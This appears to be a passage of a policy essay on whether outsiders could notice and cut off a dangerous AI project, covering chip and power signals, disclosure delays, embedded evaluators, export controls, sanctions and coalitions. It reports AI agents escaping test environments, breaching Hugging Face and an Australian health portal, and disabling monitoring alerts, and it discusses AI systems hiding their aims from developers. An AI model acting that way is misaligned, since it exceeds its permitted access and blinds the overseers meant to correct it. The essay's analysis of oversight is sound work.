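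If METR's doubling is right and applies to software alone, the earlier ninefold yearly growth in effective compute would become 81-fold. If chips still only tripled, software would have to improve 27-fold a year, or about 7-fold under the 1.4 estimate. A project that kept up the 27-fold gain after a cutoff would grow its effective compute about 25-fold a year, faster than it grew with new chips before AI began to help. These numbers come from tests with clear answers, and abilities that need more judgement may be improving more slowly.

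METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that judgment and was studying a company whose chip supply was growing. AI systems that do research need a lot of computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A project without new chips could make a similar shift only by taking computing power away from experiments, training or customers.

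## Would outsiders notice in time?

METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company let METR's researchers in. A chipmaker in Taiwan or a government in Europe could not have done the same. How soon outsiders notice a danger therefore depends on whether they can see signs of it themselves or have to be told by someone inside.

### What shows from outside

| Sign | Who can see it | What it leaves open |
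|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chipmakers, cloud companies, governments that license exports | What the chips are for |
| Buildings and power use | Utilities, planning officials, anyone with satellite photographs | What is running inside |
| Released models | Everyone | How much better the unreleased ones are |
| Unreleased models | Staff, and evaluators whom the company lets in | How the models behave outside tests |
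| Algorithms | The researchers who use them, and spies | How much more they will yield at larger scale |
| An AI system's intentions | Perhaps nobody | Whether it behaves well only when it expects scrutiny |

Large amounts of hardware are hard to hide. A site drawing a gigawatt needs a grid connection or its own gas turbines, and it gives off nearly all that power as heat. But outside estimates of how much hardware a company has are rough. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, for example, covered a wide range.

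Software progress is much harder to detect from outside. A project's effective compute depends on both its software and its chips, but its power use depends only on how many chips it runs and how hard they work. If the chips are always busy, the project uses the same amount of electricity whether its software improves threefold in a year or 27-fold. A chip cutoff would make the outward signs even more misleading. On the earlier assumptions of a 9% annual chip loss and a threefold software gain, the project would appear to be shrinking because it used 9% less electricity after a year, while its effective compute grew to 2.7 times its starting level.

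A project might also move chips from customers to research. Customers could notice slower service or tighter limits, but a busy month can cause the same problems. The public learned of OpenAI's 100-fold shift of research compute towards its own coding AI only because OpenAI reported it.

A small project is harder to spot. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model would draw about 3 megawatts with their servers and cooling, less than 1/600 of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

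### What companies keep to themselves

Outsiders who judge a company by its released models see an earlier stage of its work. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR described them on 5 November. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts showed that OpenAI had a model better at mathematics than any the public could use. They are weaker evidence about other skills, such as hacking or long-range planning, and outsiders saw them only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

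People who study AI closely also underestimated what was happening. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

An AI system's intentions may be hidden even from its developer. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited an OpenAI report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Tests offer limited help. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize from results beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

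### How long it took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide actual delays to measure. In the table, the delay runs from the start of the event.

| Event | Began | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | The public, from Hugging Face on 16 July and from OpenAI on 21 July | 5 to 10 days |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | The government, from OpenAI on 10 September | 83 days |
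| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | The public, from Anthropic on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's progress roughly doubles in pace | About October 2025 | The public, from METR on 5 November 2026 | About 13 months |

The quickest notice came from a victim, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and noticed an intrusion into its own servers. OpenAI says it learned that its agents had escaped only after Hugging Face told it of the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the testing environment.

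Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament show the stages of the delay between the Medicare breach and its announcement, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to email the Australian agency responsible. Its message sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also ordered an investigation into why the government's own systems had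 missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

These delays probably understate the problem, because they cover only events that somebody eventually found. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

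The acceleration at Anthropic had no victim who could report it. Outsiders had some warning before November, because Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, but they had no independent measurement of the speedup. Some of the delay in noticing was unavoidable, because a change of pace takes months to stand out from the noise in test scores.

None of these events was the start of a bid for dominance, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly outsiders would notice one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, outsiders took three months to notice, about as long as in the Medicare case and a quarter of a 12-month window. In the software intelligence explosion described earlier, with an initial eightfold speedup and returns to research of 1.2, software would become almost ten times as efficient in 83 days.

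### Could spies and leaks fill the gap?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rival states can't reliably track each other's progress towards superintelligence. He is criticizing the proposal that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, but his argument applies equally to supply cutoffs.

Arnold's main point is that computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things to count but poor measures of progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. He also thinks that progress may come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow, and that they would have to watch many laboratories, some spread over several sites. Spying is also risky, because a state that steals a rival's methods to monitor its progress can use them to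 catch up.

Outsiders could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. Each side could also spread false information to appear further behind than it was.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek had weeks earlier published a description of how it trained V3, the model R1 was built on. Officials may have been surprised because they weren't paying attention.

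The usual reply is that big projects leak. The proposal's defenders expect cyber-espionage against AI projects to be relatively easy, and Arnold himself calls security at Western laboratories shockingly lax. He thinks American agencies would find it harder to spy on Chinese laboratories, which have close ties to a government with far fewer limits on domestic surveillance, although many Chinese firms release their models openly. The reply is therefore strongest for a foreign intelligence service watching an American company. It offers little reassurance about an outsider such as ASML, which has no spies and would depend on what its government chose to tell it.

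The number of people who know a secret also matters. If $n$ people know and each has a probability $p$ of revealing it within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, a secret that 1,000 people share gets out 99% of the time, and one that 50 people share gets out 22% of the time. A project that hands its research to AI systems needs fewer people to know, so leaks should become rarer as the danger grows. Fear also makes each person less likely to leak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If the project is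 an AI system hiding its aims from its developer, there may be no human insider to leak them.

### Reporting duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

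These deadlines shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August and a 15-day limit had applied, Australia would have heard after 69 days instead of 83. A 72-hour limit would have cut that to 57. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

The California law probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach anyway. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed, though it separately covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also regularly summarize for the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the state still depends on how honestly and how well they do those assessments.

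OpenAI has promised more than the law requires. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents even when it is unsure of their significance. But Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Foreign suppliers and governments have no subpoena power over the company.

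### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators with access like an employee's could watch models during training, question staff and report incidents. They could therefore see unreleased models and new algorithms, which outsiders otherwise miss. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access.

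OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

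The terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI also limit what evaluators may reveal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

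Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

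Even with these limits, evaluators could help outsiders notice much sooner. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk at Anthropic despite the redactions. But a six-week pilot like the one in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers only a short period, and evaluators can't warn of changes that happen after they leave. They also have to be invited, and a secret state programme wouldn't invite outsiders.

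A regular public measure of software progress would help outsiders notice if a project were pulling ahead. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models, before their later training, over time and suggested that the industry use it to judge the pace of progress (Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*). A steep fall in perplexity at constant training compute would show software progress that can't be seen in electricity use, though outsiders would be relying on the company's own numbers.

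### Counting and inspecting chips

The most demanding remedy comes from MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. Members would find existing AI chips through sales records, intelligence, inspections, whistleblowers and monitoring of power use, and would track new ones from the factory. They would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

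At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. If OpenAI could have used all the chips it was estimated to have at the end of 2025 for one run, it would have reached $10^{24}$ in under ten minutes. Outsiders would therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access, so that they could tell whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some inspections, but engineers haven't perfected them.

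Better software would weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so a 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years to stay equally strict. At the tenfold annual rate that Epoch AI's Anson Ho prefers, it would have to do so in 14 months. Steady progress would give warning, but a single invention might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the necessary computing 7.2-fold.

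This is why they would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Monitoring these people would become less reliable as AI systems took over the research. They believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. The scheme would help outsiders notice sooner only if the coalition formed before the activity they needed to detect had begun.

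### Seeing a signal and agreeing what it means

Outsiders can see a sign clearly and still reasonably do nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a project is about to become dangerous. It then sees something, perhaps an unexplained surge in chip orders, that would appear 80% of the time if the project were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. The probability of danger rises to

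$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\% .$$

A second independent sign of equal strength would raise the probability that a project is dangerous from 17% to 46%, and a third would raise it to 77%. If the signs arrived a month apart, a government that wanted to be more likely right than wrong would wait two months after the first. A cautious government might act at 17%, but it would then often punish harmless projects.

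People also interpret the same event according to their own responsibilities. OpenAI's email to Australia described a security vulnerability, and the agency's staff checked it and worked on securing the server. Their job did not include asking what the intrusion implied about the AI system behind it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do, which suggests that the whole industry needs better safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called it the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. His interpretation suggests that a court order against OpenAI is needed.

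Privileged access doesn't settle such questions either. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about some of them (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It found that AI was probably causing most of the acceleration but could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*). A reader could take this finding as a reason to intervene at once or as a sign that there is still time.

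A trigger written in advance helps only if people can agree when a project has met it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's own safety policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

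## Could outsiders agree and act quickly enough?

Outsiders who agree that a project is dangerous still have to act together, and everyone who joins a cutoff loses money. Suppliers that keep selling can pick up the business that others give up. The time needed to coordinate therefore depends on how many parties must join and how much each would lose.

### When one holdout is enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five firms each sell a project $1 billion of interchangeable parts a year, and that any one of them could meet the whole demand. Let $m$ be the revenue a firm gives up by refusing, $h$ the loss it expects if the project becomes dominant, and $\delta$ the amount by which its refusal raises the chance that the cutoff works. Refusing pays only if

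$$\delta h > m .$$

While the other firms keep selling, $\delta$ is zero, because the project can buy the same parts elsewhere. A firm that refused would lose $1 billion and achieve nothing. If the other four have already refused, the fifth could take all $5 billion of business, but suppose its refusal would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points. A firm that expects to lose $50 billion from the project's dominance then gains $25 billion by refusing, so it joins, provided it trusts the others to keep refusing. A firm that expects to lose $6 billion gains only $3 billion, so it sells. Promises may be enough for firms that take the danger seriously, but a government would have to penalise the rest for selling.

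Even a small supplier might be able to undermine a refusal to sell by not joining it. Micron, the smallest of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, has 18% of the market, and OpenAI was running about 11% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If SK Hynix and Samsung refused to supply a project of OpenAI's size but Micron kept selling, Micron might be able to meet the project's needs by giving it priority. The project would still need a chip designer willing to sell it chips that use the memory.

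A monopoly supplier needs no coalition. Nobody else makes EUV machines, so ASML's refusal would end the supply of new ones whatever other firms did. A project also needs all of its essential inputs, so outsiders have to cut off only one. If supplier $i$ of input $j$ refuses with probability $p_{ij}$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one input stops completely is

$$1-\prod_j\left(1-\prod_i p_{ij}\right).$$

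Suppose suppliers decide independently whether to refuse. If five interchangeable suppliers each have an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is only 33%. If three monopolists each control a different input and have a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one input is cut off is 87.5%.

A refusal by ASML would take a long time to constrain the project, and its home government controls most of the ways to cut it off quickly. Foreign outsiders who want to act quickly therefore usually need one another's cooperation.

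### How long allies took to match the American chip rules

The United States introduced its rules on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China on 7 October 2022. The rules would have been much weaker if China could have bought similar machines from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington needed both countries to adopt similar restrictions. The three governments reached a verbal deal in January 2023, according to TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports* (2023).

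Japan published draft rules on 31 March, and the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2023) notes that the public could comment on them until 29 April. The ministry issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. That was 289 days after the American rules. The Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March, published the order on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 September, 329 days after the American rules. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) explains that the last two months gave companies time to adapt.

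The outsiders in the earlier example took three months to notice the danger. At Japan's pace, they would have imposed their cutoff after 12 and a half months, just after the 12-month window closed. But nobody treated the chip rules as an emergency. The governments reached their verbal deal within four months, then spent six or seven more on drafting, consultation and notice.

The allies still haven't fully matched American export controls. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are allowed to service advanced machines in Chinese factories, but their American competitors are not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, Washington would extend its own rules to their exports through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods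 made with American technology (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*), so allies could have five to eight months to comply.

The Dutch have resisted the bill, partly because ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that he aimed to stop it from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. The Netherlands accepts the case for controls and has its own, but it objects to Washington deciding how far they reach. A cutoff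 aimed at an AI project could cause the same dispute.

### What the record of sanctions adds

Governments moved much faster against Russia. The United States announced broad export controls on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the European Union adopted its own within two days. Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves within a week. More than 30 countries eventually joined the export controls.

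The governments that sanctioned Russia in 2022 had prepared for months, because American intelligence had warned them that it would invade Ukraine, and nobody could dispute the invasion once it happened. Their first measures were also fairly cheap for them. They moved more slowly on measures that cost them more. The EU's ban on seaborne Russian crude oil took effect on 5 December, 284 days after the invasion, and Hungary and others won an exemption for oil that came by pipeline.

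Russia also got around the controls. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods important on the battlefield, including microchips, were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the controls. Much of the trade passed through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia often paid more and waited longer, but an AI project that needed a few thousand more chips might accept the higher prices and delays.

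Studies of sanctions disagree about how often they work. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007) counted about 34% of cases since the First World War as at least partial successes. It scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demands and on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. Sanctions with modest aims succeeded about half the time, and more ambitious ones less than a third of the time.

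Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, so by his count sanctions had worked in about 4% of cases. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands and there was no more credible explanation for the concession. Of the 35 cases he rejected, he thought force had decided the outcome in 18, the target never gave in in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear.

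Both counts can miss threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions. Daniel Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that many of the successes happen at that stage. Findings also differ on whether coalitions help. Early studies found that sanctions by one country succeeded more often than joint ones, but Bapat and Morgan (2009) found the opposite with a larger dataset in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*.

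These success rates apply best to outsiders who want to bargain with a state, because they measure whether a government changed its policy, not whether it ran out of supplies. For outsiders trying to stop a project physically, leaks like those to Russia matter more.

### One government acting alone

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Three days later, on 12 June, the US government directed it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

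The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, which found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in giving this warning, but it obeyed the directive immediately while disputing the reason for it.

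The order shows how quickly a government can act when it already has the legal power and the company complies. But it wasn't a supply cutoff, because it left Anthropic's chips and electricity alone and did not stop the company training new models. If an AI system were hiding from its developer, or a company had decided to defy the law, an order to the developer would not shut the system down, and the government would have to go to the cloud companies or the utilities.

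A single government can also be slow to decide. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese firms using American chips in data centres abroad, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. But Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the department's delays in restricting some NVIDIA chips. President Trump had put off tougher limits, saying he didn't want to "insult China" just before visiting.

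| Measure | Who had to decide | Clock starts at | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | The models' launch | 3 days |
| US rule on chips for data centres abroad | US government | Announcement | 3 days |
| First export controls on Russia | United States, EU | Invasion of Ukraine | Same day to 2 days |
| EU ban on seaborne Russian crude | EU members | Invasion of Ukraine | 284 days |
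| Japanese controls on chip machinery | Japan, under US pressure | US rules of October 2022 | 289 days |
| Dutch controls on chip machinery | Netherlands, under US pressure | US rules of October 2022 | 329 days |

### A coalition of middle powers

If the leading project's own government supports it, other states would have to act without the outsider that could move fastest. One detailed proposal is for middle powers, meaning states too weak to win an AI race themselves, to make a binding agreement to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The proposal predicts that without such an agreement, many of these states will ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

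Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. The agreement would also define red lines for dangerous AI research. As a state crossed more serious lines, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that such research is as threatening as an armed attack.

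The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This addresses the need for assurance, because the restrictions bind nobody until enough others have signed. As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow too. The drafters hope that a superpower would eventually join to isolate its rival, and that the rival would then have to follow.

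The 20% thresholds for population and output are a poor measure of control over AI supplies. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together would meet both, but they would control little of the chip supply chain beyond ASML's machines and their optics. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have under 3% of the world's people and about 7% of its output, but their firms make all the EUV machines, almost all the leading AI processors and more than four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory. A small group of suppliers could therefore do more to restrict the project's hardware than a coalition that met both thresholds without them. But the small group would be more exposed to retaliation, which the larger coalition is meant to spread across more members.

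The drafters concede that the plan could fail because of timing. If a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach, it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even full isolation might not stop it. One drafter expects that economic measures would then at best slow the superpowers' projects while middle powers prepared military deterrence. If isolation works only while a superpower thinks victory is far off, members have to join before the danger is obvious, when they have the least reason to do so.

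A critic also objected that members would promise to share the cost of retaliation, but the United States could pressure them one at a time and make leaving early attractive. The reply was that the agreement could impose very heavy penalties on members that left, and that governments convinced of the danger would be hard to tempt. Penalties alone probably wouldn't hold a newly formed coalition together, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and could threaten a wavering member with at least as much lost trade as a coalition that had only just reached 20% could.

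Some advisers already recommend separate deals. Forethought suggests that middle powers, which the United States needs to beat China, help it in return for a share of the benefits. The coalition would lose a potential member each time a government took this advice. Middle powers can't easily rely on their own AI projects either. Brookings (2026) expects five American technology companies to make capital investments of over $700 billion in 2026, which no group of middle powers could match.

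Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem of retaliation by having the United States and China lead the coalition. MIRI acknowledges that countries outside it would still be a burden, since members would have to monitor them and could lose researchers to them. To attract members, the coalition would offer access to supervised computing and block AI services provided by non-members. As evidence that rivals can cooperate, MIRI's *The Coalition* cites China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran, which fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq. In both cases the enemy was already seizing territory, but a dangerous AI project might give no comparable warning.

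### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Much of the time Japan and the Netherlands took went on work that governments could do before a crisis. They could list the goods, draft the orders and tell companies what to expect. They would then only have to decide whether a project had crossed the line.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement describes some of these procedures. According to MIRI, members with credible concerns could demand an inspection within 24 hours. Responses would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A technical body could change the limits on training runs or chip clusters immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the members' council objected, so members who wanted to act wouldn't first have to persuade everyone else. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large chip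 clusters.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar default. If a party complained that Iran had broken its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic trigger can therefore settle when a penalty legally begins, but it doesn't ensure that every supplier applies it.

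How much time a trigger saves also depends on what sets it off. Governments can check fairly quickly whether a project has turned inspectors away or installed an undeclared cluster. They would struggle to agree on whether AI had begun to speed up research dramatically, just as Anthropic and its evaluators struggled to. Simple triggers would save the most time, but they could miss a project that became dangerous through better software on chips it had already declared. Publishing a limit also lets a project know how far it can go without being punished.

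### Where US–China talks stand

In May 2026 Bessent announced plans for a US–China protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use different names because Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

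On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it.

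A working channel could shorten notice time if each government reported its own incidents honestly. None of these announcements includes a limit on AI development, a trigger or a commitment to withhold anything. The two governments are still rivals over chips. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and Bessent said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Jetten planned to raise the MATCH Act with the Americans at the summit.

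## Would outsiders cut off a project they rely on?

A government, chipmaker or cloud company that could cut off a leading AI project may also use its models, sell it hardware or own its shares. Even if these outsiders could agree on a cutoff in time, they might hold back because it would hurt them too.

### Who loses more, and sooner

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which studied how states, especially Nazi Germany, turned trade into political influence. Both partners lose if trade stops, and the one that would lose less has power over the other. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more. Hirschman also considered how long and painful the weaker country's adjustment would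 be, and how many of its people had come to depend on the trade, since they would press their government to give way.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, extended this from pairs of countries to networks. A government with legal authority over a network's hub can shut others out of it or watch what passes through it. Banks around the world, for example, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had sanctioned, and Iran had nothing comparable to switch to. In AI, the United States has authority over NVIDIA, the biggest cloud companies and the leading model developers, and the Netherlands has authority over ASML.

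A simple model puts both sides' losses on one scale. Suppose outsiders refuse the project supplies, and it responds by ending their access to its AI. Each side has $b$ months before the loss starts to hurt, then loses $\ell$ a month, and gives in once it has lost $V$, the most it would pay to get its way. With $p$ for the project and $o$ for the outsiders, the outsiders win if

$$b_p + \frac{V_p}{\ell_p} < b_o + \frac{V_o}{\ell_o} .$$

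In an example with invented numbers, outsiders refuse to sell chips to the project, which feels no effect for 12 months. It then loses $2 billion a month and would accept losing $20 billion, so it lasts 22 months. The outsiders lose $1 billion a month from the first day and would accept losing $10 billion, so they give in after 10 months, even though the project's monthly loss is twice theirs. If they had instead cut off rented computing, costing the project $10 billion a month from the start, it would have given in after two months. Leverage therefore depends on how the two sides' losses compare and how soon each side feels them, not only on the project's dependence.

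The model assumes there is some loss the project would not accept. A state programme that believed its survival was at stake, or an AI system pursuing its own aims, might accept any loss. Outsiders could then succeed only by withholding something the project physically cannot run without.

### What a cutoff would cost the outsiders

NVIDIA depends heavily on AI sales, but refusing a single project would cost it much less than losing the whole AI market. It reported that data centres brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, or 93%, and most of that came from AI. If OpenAI's share of NVIDIA's data-centre sales matched its 11% share of the world's working AI chips, refusing it would put about $10 billion a quarter at risk. NVIDIA could probably sell most of those chips to other buyers while TSMC's advanced production lines are fully booked.

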